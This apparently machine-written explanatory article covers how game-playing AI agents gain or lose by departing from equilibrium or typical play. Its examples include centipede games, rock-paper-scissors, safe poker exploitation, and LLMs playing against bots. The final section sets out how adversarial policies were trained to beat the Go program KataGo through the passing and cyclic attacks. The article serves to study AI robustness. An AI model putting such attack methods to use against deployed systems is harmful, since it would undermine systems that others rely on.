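# How AI agents gain or lose by departing from typical play

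## What counts as deviating, and how is a gain measured?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Any such situation is a game, and the parties are its players. Poker, an auction and two neighbouring shops setting prices are all games. A player's strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation that could arise in the game, and the player's payoff is a number, in money or points, that measures how well the game turned out for that player.

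AI agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, now play many of these games against people and each other. An agent can play as the theory prescribes, as people usually do, or as a standard learning algorithm would. Any of these can serve as the baseline, and an agent deviates when it plays differently from that baseline. Whether deviating produces a gain depends heavily on which baseline is used and whose payoff is counted.

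### Best responses and equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. Two players choose, at the same moment and without talking, whether to cooperate or to defect. A payoff matrix lists every combination, here with the agent's payoff written first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the others. Defecting is the agent's best response whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The partner faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each. That pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. A Nash equilibrium isn't necessarily a good result for the players. Here, both would prefer the 3 each they would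 get if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone.

Suppose the agent and its partner are both cooperating and the agent switches to defection. Its payoff rises by 2, the partner's falls by 3, and the total payoff (the sum over all players) falls by 1, from 6 to 5. If both are defecting and the agent switches to cooperation, it loses 1, the partner gains 4, and the total rises by 3. In this game, both deviations move the agent's payoff and the total in opposite directions.

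The prisoner's dilemma is a non-zero-sum game because the players' total payoff depends on how they play, so both can gain or lose together. In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors played for a point a round, one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Any predictable move in rock-paper-scissors loses to an opponent who anticipates it, so the equilibrium is a mixed strategy, which picks moves at random with set probabilities, in this case a third each. If a player instead throws rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of a point per round. That quarter point is the player's exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent could win beyond what equilibrium play would concede. Always playing paper is much more exploitable, because an opponent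 who always throws scissors wins a full point per round.

### What repetition changes

So far the games are one-shot, meaning that the players meet once. When the same two players meet repeatedly, today's choice can affect how the other plays tomorrow. One possible rule is "cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for good". If there is a chance w of another round after each one, two players who both follow this rule expect 3/(1 − w) points each. A player who defects against this rule gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good whenever w is 1/2 or more. Mutual cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, because the threat of later punishment removes the gain from defecting.

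This argument fails if the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. Their play in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect the last one, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. Always defecting is an equilibrium even without a known last round. Repeated games often have many equilibria, so saying that an agent "departed from equilibrium" is incomplete without saying which one.

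### Three baselines that disagree

The baseline can be equilibrium, typical play, or the behaviour of a common learning algorithm. Typical play is what most players in a given population do, whether or not it is an equilibrium. A learning algorithm is a program that adjusts its play to the payoffs it receives.

The centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, pulls equilibrium and typical play apart. Two players take turns. Whoever is on move can take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which lets the pot grow and hands the choice to the other. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran the first laboratory version with students. In their four-stage game the payoffs, in cents, were these:

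| How the game ends | First mover | Second mover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover takes at stage 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Second mover takes at stage 2 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| First mover takes at stage 3 | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Second mover takes at stage 4 | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Nobody takes | 640 | 160 | 800 |

Game theorists solve this game by working backward from the last stage. At stage 4, the second mover takes because 320 cents is better than 160. Expecting this, the first mover takes at stage 3 to get 160 instead of 80. By the same reasoning, the second mover takes at stage 2 and the first mover takes at stage 1. In equilibrium, the game therefore ends at the first move, and the players receive a total of 50 cents out of a possible 800.

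Hardly anyone takes at the first opportunity. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) counts 37 games that ended there among McKelvey and Palfrey's 662, which included versions longer than four stages. Most of the four-stage games ended at stage 2 or 3. An agent that takes at once therefore follows equilibrium but deviates from typical play.

Passing at stage 1 always raises the players' combined earnings and gives the second mover more than 10 cents. The first mover gains only if the game continues past stage 2; otherwise they get 20 cents instead of 40. A first mover who plans to pass once and then take earns more on average by passing if the second mover takes at stage 2 less than six times in seven (20q + 160(1 − q) exceeds 40 when q, the chance of a take, is below 6/7). Real second movers pass often enough that, as Iriberri and colleagues point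 out, the best response to typical behaviour is to pass in the early rounds. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, reports that one player left with $75, compared with the $7 that equilibrium play would have brought. This comparison overstates the gain from passing, because the $75 must come from a longer or higher-stakes version of the game. Ten of the four-stage games above, plus the $3 show-up fee, pay a first mover at most $67.

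Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, had people play a six-stage game in which the pot starts at 40 units and grows by 40 at each step, and whoever takes gets three-quarters of it. In one version, passing to the end gave both players an equal split, and people took at a roughly constant rate of 20 percent per stage. If the second mover takes at that rate on their first turn, a first mover who passes once and then takes expects 76 units, compared with 30 from the equilibrium move of taking at once. The second mover's expected payoff rises from 10 to 36 and the expected total from 40 to 112, so both players gain on average from the departure.

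Typical play is not the best response to itself either. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) takes the distribution of stopping times in an earlier centipede experiment, computes what each stopping time would have earned against that distribution, and finds that subjects on average stopped too early. An agent could therefore beat the human average by going on somewhat longer than people do, which deviates from both equilibrium and typical play.

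Researchers disagree about why people pass. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed that players suspect a few of their opponents are altruists, in which case even a selfish player gains by passing early. Caltech researchers then tested a version in which the pot never grows and starts out evenly split, so an altruist has no reason to pass. Over half of the games still went beyond the first move. Iriberri and colleagues designed 16 centipede games to separate the explanations and also found almost no role for altruism. They attribute most passing to mistakes and to limited reasoning about what the other player will do. However, Saponara and colleagues find that people who depart from equilibrium show more concern for others in a separate task. The constant-pot result looks like the stronger evidence, though both explanations could be partly right. The reason for passing affects how a gain is measured,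 because money understates the payoff of someone who passes out of goodwill.

Typical play also depends on who is playing and how their choices are collected. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) list replications of the departure from equilibrium across many subject pools and payoff schemes. But their own subjects stopped later when they committed to a stopping point in advance than when they moved turn by turn.

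In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, on the six-stage game with step-by-step reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took almost every time. When the game ended in an equal split, GPT-5.1 passed at every stage, while its successor GPT-5.4 took from the third stage on. The experiment recorded choices but not earnings, which can be calculated from the payoffs. A first mover who passes to a model that always takes gets 20 instead of 30, while the model gets 60 instead of 10, so the total doubles to 80. If the model always passes, as GPT-5.1 did in the equal-split version, a first mover who takes at stage 5 gets 150 and the model gets 50. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B mostly failed a comprehension test on the rules,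 so their textbook play is not strong evidence of strategic insight.

The learning-algorithm baseline can conflict with both of the others. Many standard algorithms are no-regret learners, whose average payoff ends up no worse than that of the best single action in hindsight. If the learner played a₁, a₂, … and the partner b₁, b₂, …, its average regret after T rounds is

(1/T) · [maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)],

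where u is the learner's payoff and a ranges over single actions repeated throughout. A no-regret learner drives this quantity to zero or below. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting would have earned 2 more in every round where the learner cooperated with a cooperating partner, and 1 more where it cooperated with a defector. Regret can only vanish if the learner all but stops cooperating. The formula holds the partner's past moves as they were, though, and so ignores that the partner might have gone on cooperating with a kinder player. Against the punishing rule described earlier, a no-regret learner ends up near 1 point per round where steady cooperation would have brought 3.

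### Four measures of gain

The most direct measure of a gain is the agent's own payoff minus what it would have earned by conforming in the same game against the same counterpart. Experimenters can't observe that second payoff, so they estimate it, usually by having other players conform.

One can also compare the agent's payoff with the counterpart's. Some strategies aim at this comparison, such as an extortionate strategy, which holds its own surplus at a fixed multiple of the other player's. People easily confuse beating the opponent with earning more than the agent otherwise would have. If an agent defects in all ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against the punishing partner, it collects 5 and then nine 1s, for a total of 14, while the partner collects 0 and then nine 1s, for a total of 9. Had the agent cooperated throughout, each side would have earned 30. An agent can also earn less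 than its opponent but more than it would in equilibrium. When the second mover takes at stage 4 of the four-stage centipede game, the first mover gets 80 cents to the second mover's 320, which is still twice the 40 cents it would get from equilibrium play. A higher payoff and a wider margin always go together only in two-player zero-sum games.

Total payoff is another separate measure, and it can fall even when the agent gains. Against that same punishing partner, the agent earns the most by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, which brings it 32. The partner gets 27, so the total is 59, one less than under full cooperation.

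Exploitability measures how much a strategy could lose to the opponent best able to beat it, regardless of how much it has lost so far. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player can profit by always playing paper for a long time before anyone plays scissors, but the strategy is exploitable throughout. The measure works best in two-player zero-sum games, because in other games the opponent who earns the most against a strategy may not be the one who harms it most.

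### Agents that have stopped learning

"Learning agent" can mean a program that learns over many practice games and then plays with a frozen strategy, or one that keeps adjusting while it plays. An opponent is fixed if its strategy stays the same during play, and adapting if it changes its strategy in response to what happens.

Whether the partner adapts largely decides whether a gain lasts. Against a fixed partner that always cooperates, defecting earns 2 extra points every round until the match ends or somebody retrains the partner. If the partner learns to defect after ten rounds, the agent is 20 points ahead at that point, but it then earns 1 point per round instead of the 3 it would have earned from continued cooperation. After ten more rounds the gain is gone, and from then on the agent is worse off for having deviated. An agent that looks ahead may prefer to choose its strategy based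 on the response it will provoke. The benchmark for this is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy first and letting the other best-respond.

A fixed program can still react to its opponent, as the punishing rule does when it responds to a defection on the next move. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed during a match, but its play can shift because its prompt can contain the earlier rounds. In one experiment in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), the opponent's strategy changed midway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the models adjusted to the change more slowly than people did.

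People also adapt, which can shrink or increase the gain from deviating. Westveld and Hoff (2010), in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, reanalysed 281 of the four-stage games and found that play moved toward equilibrium by about 0.067 of a stage per game, or a little over half a stage across a ten-game session. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) found a somewhat faster move. A first mover who profits from passing would profit less as second movers learn to take sooner. But in the version with an equal split at the end, Saponara and colleagues saw the opposite: the share of games that stopped at the first step fell from 30 percent in the first round to 15 percent in the second. Playing one game made people more willing to pass, so passing to them became a better bet.

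## What does leaving equilibrium earn in a zero-sum game?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least a fixed average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent could push the player below that value by changing strategy, the opponent would gain from the change because the game is zero-sum, so the original pair of strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

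The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, but in poker it depends on the seat. Kuhn poker is a miniature version with three cards, in which each player puts in one chip, receives one card and can bet one more chip. Its value is −1/18 of a chip per hand for the player who acts first and +1/18 for the other, so an equilibrium player who alternates seats at worst breaks even on average.

Equilibrium play wins little. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move a third of the time averages zero even against someone who throws rock every round. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, a forum post by a programmer who built bots for the game, reports that the top bots win close to 80 percent of their matches against the other bots. A bot playing at random would win about half.

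In poker, equilibrium play profits from some mistakes, such as folding the best hand. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) calculated how much it earns from several weak Kuhn poker players. Against one who never bets or calls, equilibrium play makes 0.14 chips per hand, while a best response makes 1 chip. Against a "maniac", who bets too much, and a "nit", who bets or calls only with the king, it makes nothing, while a best response makes 0.25.

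The guarantee fails with three or more players, because one player's loss may go to someone other than the player who changed strategy. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and whoever is the odd one out pays a point to each of the others. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random, since everyone averages zero and nobody gains by switching alone. It is also an equilibrium for all three always to show heads. But if one player chooses at random while the other two always show heads, the random player is the odd one out half the time and loses a point per round on average, while the others gain half a point each. Everyone is playing an equilibrium strategy, but the strategies come from different equilibria. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) points out that what counts as optimal play remains an open question even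 in very small zero-sum games with more than two players and hidden information.

### Trading risk for gain

Always playing paper earns 0.25 points per round against the previous section's rock-heavy opponent (rock half the time, the other moves a quarter each), but it loses one point per round if the opponent switches to always playing scissors.

An agent can reduce this risk by playing paper with probability p and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. On average, it then earns 0.25p per round against the rock-heavy opponent and loses p per round in the worst case, against an opponent who always throws scissors. Lowering p reduces the gain and the loss in proportion. If the agent expects to face one of these two opponents, deviating earns more on average than equilibrium play only when the rock-heavy opponent is more than 80 percent likely, whatever p is.

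There is a better way to spend the same risk. The agent can keep rock at a third and move weight from scissors, its worst move against this opponent, to paper:

| Agent's strategy | Payoff per round against the rock-heavy opponent | Worst case per round |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Always-paper with p = 1/3, otherwise equilibrium | +0.08 | −0.33 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3, no scissors | +0.17 | −0.33 |
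| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

Compared with always playing paper, the rock-and-paper mix keeps two-thirds of the gain for a third of the risk.

Restricted Nash response finds such mixes in games too large to work out by hand. The agent solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow a fixed model of its behaviour with probability c and is otherwise free to best-respond to the agent. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the solution is equilibrium play when c is below 2/3, the rock-and-paper mix when c is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper above that. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) explains that this is equivalent to setting a limit on the worst-case loss and choosing the most profitable strategy within it. McCracken and Bowling's *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* had already proposed strategies with such a limit, calling a strategy ε-safe if it can lose at most ε relative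 to the value of the game.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* applied restricted Nash responses to two-player Texas Hold'em. The resulting strategies were much harder to exploit than best responses and still exploited the tendency they targeted.

In some games, even a small departure from equilibrium can lose as much as it can gain. In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails, and one wins a point if they match and loses a point if they don't. There are only two moves, and neither is a bad one that the player could simply stop using. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) considers a player who has a prediction of the opponent's move and follows it with weight λ, playing the equilibrium otherwise. If the prediction is right, the player earns λ on average, which is 1 − λ short of the best possible result. If it is wrong, the player loses λ on average and falls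 1 + λ short. The two shortfalls always add up to 2, and the paper proves that no strategy can improve on this trade-off.

### Risking only what the opponent gives away

All of these methods risk doing worse than equilibrium. Ganzfried and Sandholm once conjectured that this was unavoidable, but they disproved the conjecture for repeated games in *Safe opponent exploitation* (2012).

Their method depends on what they call gifts. An opponent gives a gift by playing a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent's, so it earns less than it could have even against an agent that is just playing equilibrium. The agent can then risk the amount it has gained from gifts and still average at least the value of the game.

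Players can't give gifts in plain rock-paper-scissors, because every move averages zero against the equilibrium mix. An opponent who always throws rock is predictable but loses nothing on average to an agent playing that mix. An agent that insists on complete safety must therefore keep playing the mix forever. The maniac and the nit in Kuhn poker give no gifts either, so equilibrium play earns nothing from them.

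Suppose the players add a fourth move that loses a point to rock, paper and scissors alike. An opponent who plays it once against an equilibrium agent gives away a point. The agent keeps a running budget k, which starts at zero and changes after each round by

kₜ₊₁ = kₜ + u(xₜ, bₜ) − v,

where xₜ is the agent's mixed strategy, bₜ is the opponent's observed move, u is the agent's expected payoff and v is the value of the game. In each round, the agent may use any strategy whose worst case is no more than k below v. With a budget of one point, it can play always-paper for one round or the rock-and-paper mix for three. If the opponent is still rock-heavy, the mix adds 2/3 to the budget whenever the opponent throws rock and subtracts 1/3 when it throws paper or scissors. The budget therefore grows by 1/6 per round on average, and the agent can go on exploiting.

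The budget counts expected winnings because an agent that bets its lucky wins isn't safe. Suppose an agent plays one random round of rock-paper-scissors and then bets any point it won on a predictable move. Against an opponent who expects that move, it ends with 0 after a first-round win, 0 after a tie and −1 after a loss, for an average of −1/3.

Poker makes the accounting harder because the agent doesn't see the opponent's whole strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm credit the agent only with what it would have won against the strategy least favourable to it that is consistent with the opponent's cards and actions. The basic version of their method requires the opponent's cards to be revealed after each hand, but real players usually don't show them after a fold. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) measures how much of this hidden behaviour an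 agent can observe without giving up its guaranteed minimum. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes agents that build counter-strategies from observed frequencies and calculate each one's worst case in the full game before using it. This requires a game small enough to solve exactly.

Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to solve exactly, so programs solve a simplified version and translate the answer back to the full game, which produces only an approximate equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini adapt safe exploitation to this situation by replacing v with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy. The agent can then exploit opponents while averaging at least that payoff, which is lower than v.

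They tested the idea in Kuhn poker with six cards, using starting strategies computed for the full game and for smaller decks. The agent always acted first, so its payoffs against good opponents were negative. These are its average payoffs per hand when it played the best response its budget allowed:

| Starting strategy | Guaranteed minimum | Random opponent, without → with exploitation | Near-equilibrium opponent, without → with exploitation |
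|---|---|---|---|
| Computed with six cards | −0.061 | 0.141 → 0.270 | −0.061 → −0.061 |
| Computed with three cards | −0.098 | 0.036 → 0.481 | −0.071 → −0.062 |

The cruder strategy earned more from the random opponent, probably because its low guaranteed minimum makes the budget grow faster. Whenever an opponent fails to punish the strategy's flaws fully, the difference counts as a gift and adds to the budget. But the agent's guarantee is also weaker, since "safe" here means no worse than a starting strategy that may itself be poor.

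The agents also faced an opponent that played randomly for 100 hands and then switched to a best response for 900. The agent in the table used its exploitation budget as it went. With the six-card starting strategy, it lost less by exploiting despite the opponent's switch, at 0.035 per hand compared with 0.041 without exploitation. Another version, which saved its exploitation for the end of the match, lost 0.042.

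### Learning to exploit in small poker games

Two systems from 2026 learn from experience to exploit opponents, but give up the formal guarantee. Murgoci and colleagues published one of them, AlphaExploitem, in May. They trained it against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider range of its past versions, and hand-coded weak players such as the maniac. Its neural network takes as input the cards and bets from every earlier hand of the session, so the agent can adjust to the opponent without further training.

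They tested it in Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, which has six cards and two betting rounds. The table shows average winnings per hand in big blinds, a standard betting unit. The last column is the average of the best-response payoffs the paper lists for each opponent.

| Weak opponents | Equilibrium play | AlphaExploitem with history hidden | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, used in training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
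| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, used in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

In all four groups, AlphaExploitem earned more than twice as much as equilibrium play, and its opponents lost correspondingly more. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers hid the earlier hands, so that part came from adapting to the particular opponent. The paper describes the agent without history as noticeably better than equilibrium in both Leduc groups, but against the new Leduc opponents the two earned practically the same. None of the weak players learned from what AlphaExploitem did. Almost all had fixed strategies, though one new Kuhn opponent alternated between two styles every 50 hands.

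In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) tried to control how far their agent departs from equilibrium. In the first phase of training, the agent played close to equilibrium while learning to predict its opponents' actions. In the second, it learned to play best responses, but the training pulled it back toward equilibrium when the opponent was hard to exploit. This pull disappeared for opponents whose exploitability was 0.40 big blinds per hand or more. They created the opponents by distorting an equilibrium strategy in six ways, such as calling or raising too often. They then tested the agent against 12 new opponents in Leduc poker, dealing the same cards to StratFormer and to an equilibrium player.

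StratFormer, published in April, earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from one opponent, an extreme maniac, from whom StratFormer won 0.839 per hand and equilibrium play won only 0.018. Without this opponent, the average gain falls to about 0.04. StratFormer did worse than equilibrium play against the three opponents closest to equilibrium. It fell furthest short, by 0.171 per hand, against a player who calls somewhat too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that the agent bluffed too much against an opponent who rarely folds.

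Against an equilibrium opponent, StratFormer earned 0.050 less per hand than equilibrium play did. At these rates, it earns more overall than equilibrium play if at least a third of its opponents resemble the 12 in the test and the rest play equilibrium. If none of its opponents play like the extreme maniac, that share has to exceed half. In a smaller test, a version trained only on best responses gained almost as much from weak opponents but lost twice as much to equilibrium play, so training StratFormer to stay closer to equilibrium looks worthwhile.

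Murgoci and colleagues report that AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against equilibrium in Leduc, but they plot the gap without giving a figure.

A small loss to an equilibrium opponent is weak evidence of safety. In rock-paper-scissors, even a player who always chooses paper loses nothing on average to an equilibrium opponent. To measure how much these agents could lose, researchers would have to train opponents specifically to beat them, as others have done with Go programs. Neither paper does this, so the agents' gains are better established than their potential losses.

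### People and language models at rock-paper-scissors

Language models can also try to exploit an opponent by reading the record of earlier rounds. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, against two simple rock-paper-scissors bots. The players' points always added up to 4 per round, so one side's gain was still the other's loss. An equilibrium player would have tied with either bot on average.

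One bot repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that had just beaten it. On average, the models outscored this bot by 14.6 points and people outscored it by 6.3. The other bot repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move it had just beaten. People outscored this bot by 24.7 points, but the models finished 15.6 points behind it. Since the total was fixed, the models earned about 7.8 points less than they would have with equilibrium play, and the bot earned about 7.8 more. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, lost by the widest margin, 52.7 points.

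Newer models did better in a larger experiment. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg et al., 2026) used existing data from 411 people who played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT OSS 120B then played 20 games against every bot. Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time, so a player who knew the rule could win at least nine rounds in ten, compared with one in three for random play.

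Everyone beat the four simplest of these bots, which chose their next move from their own last move or the opponent's. The two medium bots' next move also depended on whether they had just won, lost or tied. People and GPT OSS 120B did little better than chance against them, while both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won clearly more often. Nobody beat the most complex bot, whose rule also depended on how it had changed its move the round before.

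The other eight bots looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered them. Gemini and GPT-5.1 again won more often than people against all of them. Against the hardest two, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than random play would have, so departing from equilibrium reduced their wins. Gemini and GPT-5.1 stayed slightly above the random rate.

The stronger models' main advantage over people was that they found the rule-following bots' patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates, while GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on. To explain these differences, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to search for short programs that predict each player's choices. Judged on both accuracy and simplicity, the best program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the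 Gemini models tracked which move tends to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 looked two moves back. The researchers conclude that the stronger models won more because they kept a more detailed model of the opponent.

That is probably only part of the explanation. The medium bots' rules depend on the result of the last round, which a record of the opponent's moves alone doesn't contain. The programs for people, Gemini and GPT-5.1 all have a separate table that scores each possible move given what both players did last, and this table could learn to beat those bots. How the table learns may matter as much. The program for people updates only the score of the move it played. The programs for the stronger models also update the scores of the other moves, using what those moves would have earned, which would make learning faster. The programs are hypotheses that fit the choices, though, and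 don't show how people or models actually decide.

This version of the game was not zero-sum. A win paid 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a decided round produced 2 points in total and a tie produced none. The equilibrium is still a third each, and it guarantees an average of 0.67 points per round. But a player's gain no longer equals the opponent's loss. Against the rock-heavy opponent from earlier, the averages per round would be:

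| Agent's strategy | Agent | Opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Always paper | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

Switching to paper raises the agent's payoff by 0.58 and lowers the opponent's by 0.42. The total rises because there are fewer ties. Two players who took turns winning would do even better, averaging 1 point each per round. Because a player's score depends partly on avoiding ties, a high score alone doesn't show that the player exploited the opponent. Win rates avoid this problem, but they don't measure how much the bots lost. The models may also have had a slightly different goal, since the prompt printed in the paper explains who wins each round but doesn't mention the points.

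## Why does odd play beat superhuman Go programs?

A program can beat every human player and still be highly exploitable. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to compute a best response to a strong program, but the results of an opponent trained to beat the program give a lower bound on its exploitability.

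In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested an opponent they call an adversary against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The adversary won 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that plays far better than any human. It won with moves that strong players would consider bad, so the baseline here is ordinary strong play.

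### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network estimates how good each next move is and how likely the player is to win. The search uses these estimates to explore continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

KataGo learns by playing against itself, and training adjusts its network to predict which moves the search favours and who wins. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium. In practice, the network learns mostly from positions that arise between copies of itself, so a weakness the copies never exploit can survive. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games.

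Their adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program predicts replies with its own network. The researchers had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't need its parameters. Because the adversary started by playing at random, they first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half its games, and later gradually let KataGo search more.

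### The passing attack and the ring attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones could not have escaped capture and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these matches skip that step. The first adversary secured one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring the area around them. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 134.5 points. The games ended one move later, and KataGo lost by an average of 86 points.

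This adversary won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. A person might also pass in such a position, because human scoring would remove the scattered stones, but Wang and colleagues had configured KataGo for the computer rules, which were among the rules it had trained on. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo used 8 visits, and by 32 visits the attack no longer worked. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still undecided, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

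They then trained a new adversary against this defended version, and it learned what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary first builds a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. A Go expert on the team analysed one game in which KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 percent before move 10. The adversary began enclosing the ring at move 74, and KataGo could have saved it until move 189. Even someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving moves. In most games, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99 percent until shortly before the capture.

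The ring shape itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in some positions by changing one or two stones, which left the game almost the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such programs struggle to judge ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare. Self-play would then provide few examples to learn from.

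Odd play is not enough by itself. The researchers also tried simple strategies, such as copying KataGo's moves in mirror image or playing at random along the edge. As white, the edge strategy won 45 percent of games against KataGo without search, but none of these strategies worked well once KataGo searched with at least four visits per move.

The cyclic attack worked against much more search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games won by KataGo |
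|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 0% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| 1 million | 82% | 18% |
| 10 million | 72% | 28% |

Each game has exactly one winner, so equilibrium play with alternating colours would guarantee KataGo at least half the wins. At 4,096 visits, KataGo fell at least 47 percentage points short of that.

The last two rows come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97 to 72 percent is too large to be chance. More search therefore helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman beyond 128 visits, while 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In five positions from games it had lost, KataGo did not find a saving move even with a billion visits.

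### Beginners beat the adversary

Wang and colleagues put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary's search predicted the replies KataGo would make, not those a person would make, but the researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped it much.

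The results therefore form a circle like rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best human players, and beginners beat the adversary. Strength with this property is non-transitive, and a single rating can't describe it. The Elo system, for example, predicts that a player rated D points above another wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's Elo rating at about 4,500 with only 512 visits, over 600 points above the best human. The adversary beats KataGo 97.3 percent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. That would put the adversary above 5,100, yet it loses to novices. An agent that leaves equilibrium to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable itself, and the adversary is an extreme case.

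A weaker opponent can be harder to exploit. As the adversary learned to beat the latest KataGo without search, it began to lose more often to a much earlier version. The expert thinks this is because the early version often makes seemingly unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group under attack.

### Other programs and human imitators

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

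Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not built. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He beat Leela Zero even when it used 100,000 visits. A person can probably transfer the attack to other programs more easily because a person can keep the general plan and adjust to the actual replies, while the adversary kept predicting KataGo's moves.

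In 2026, top professionals described both odd and ordinary ways of beating Go programs. Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing dumb, even after giving them nine stones, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). The method he described resembles the cyclic attack, but he was making a claim, not reporting a match result.

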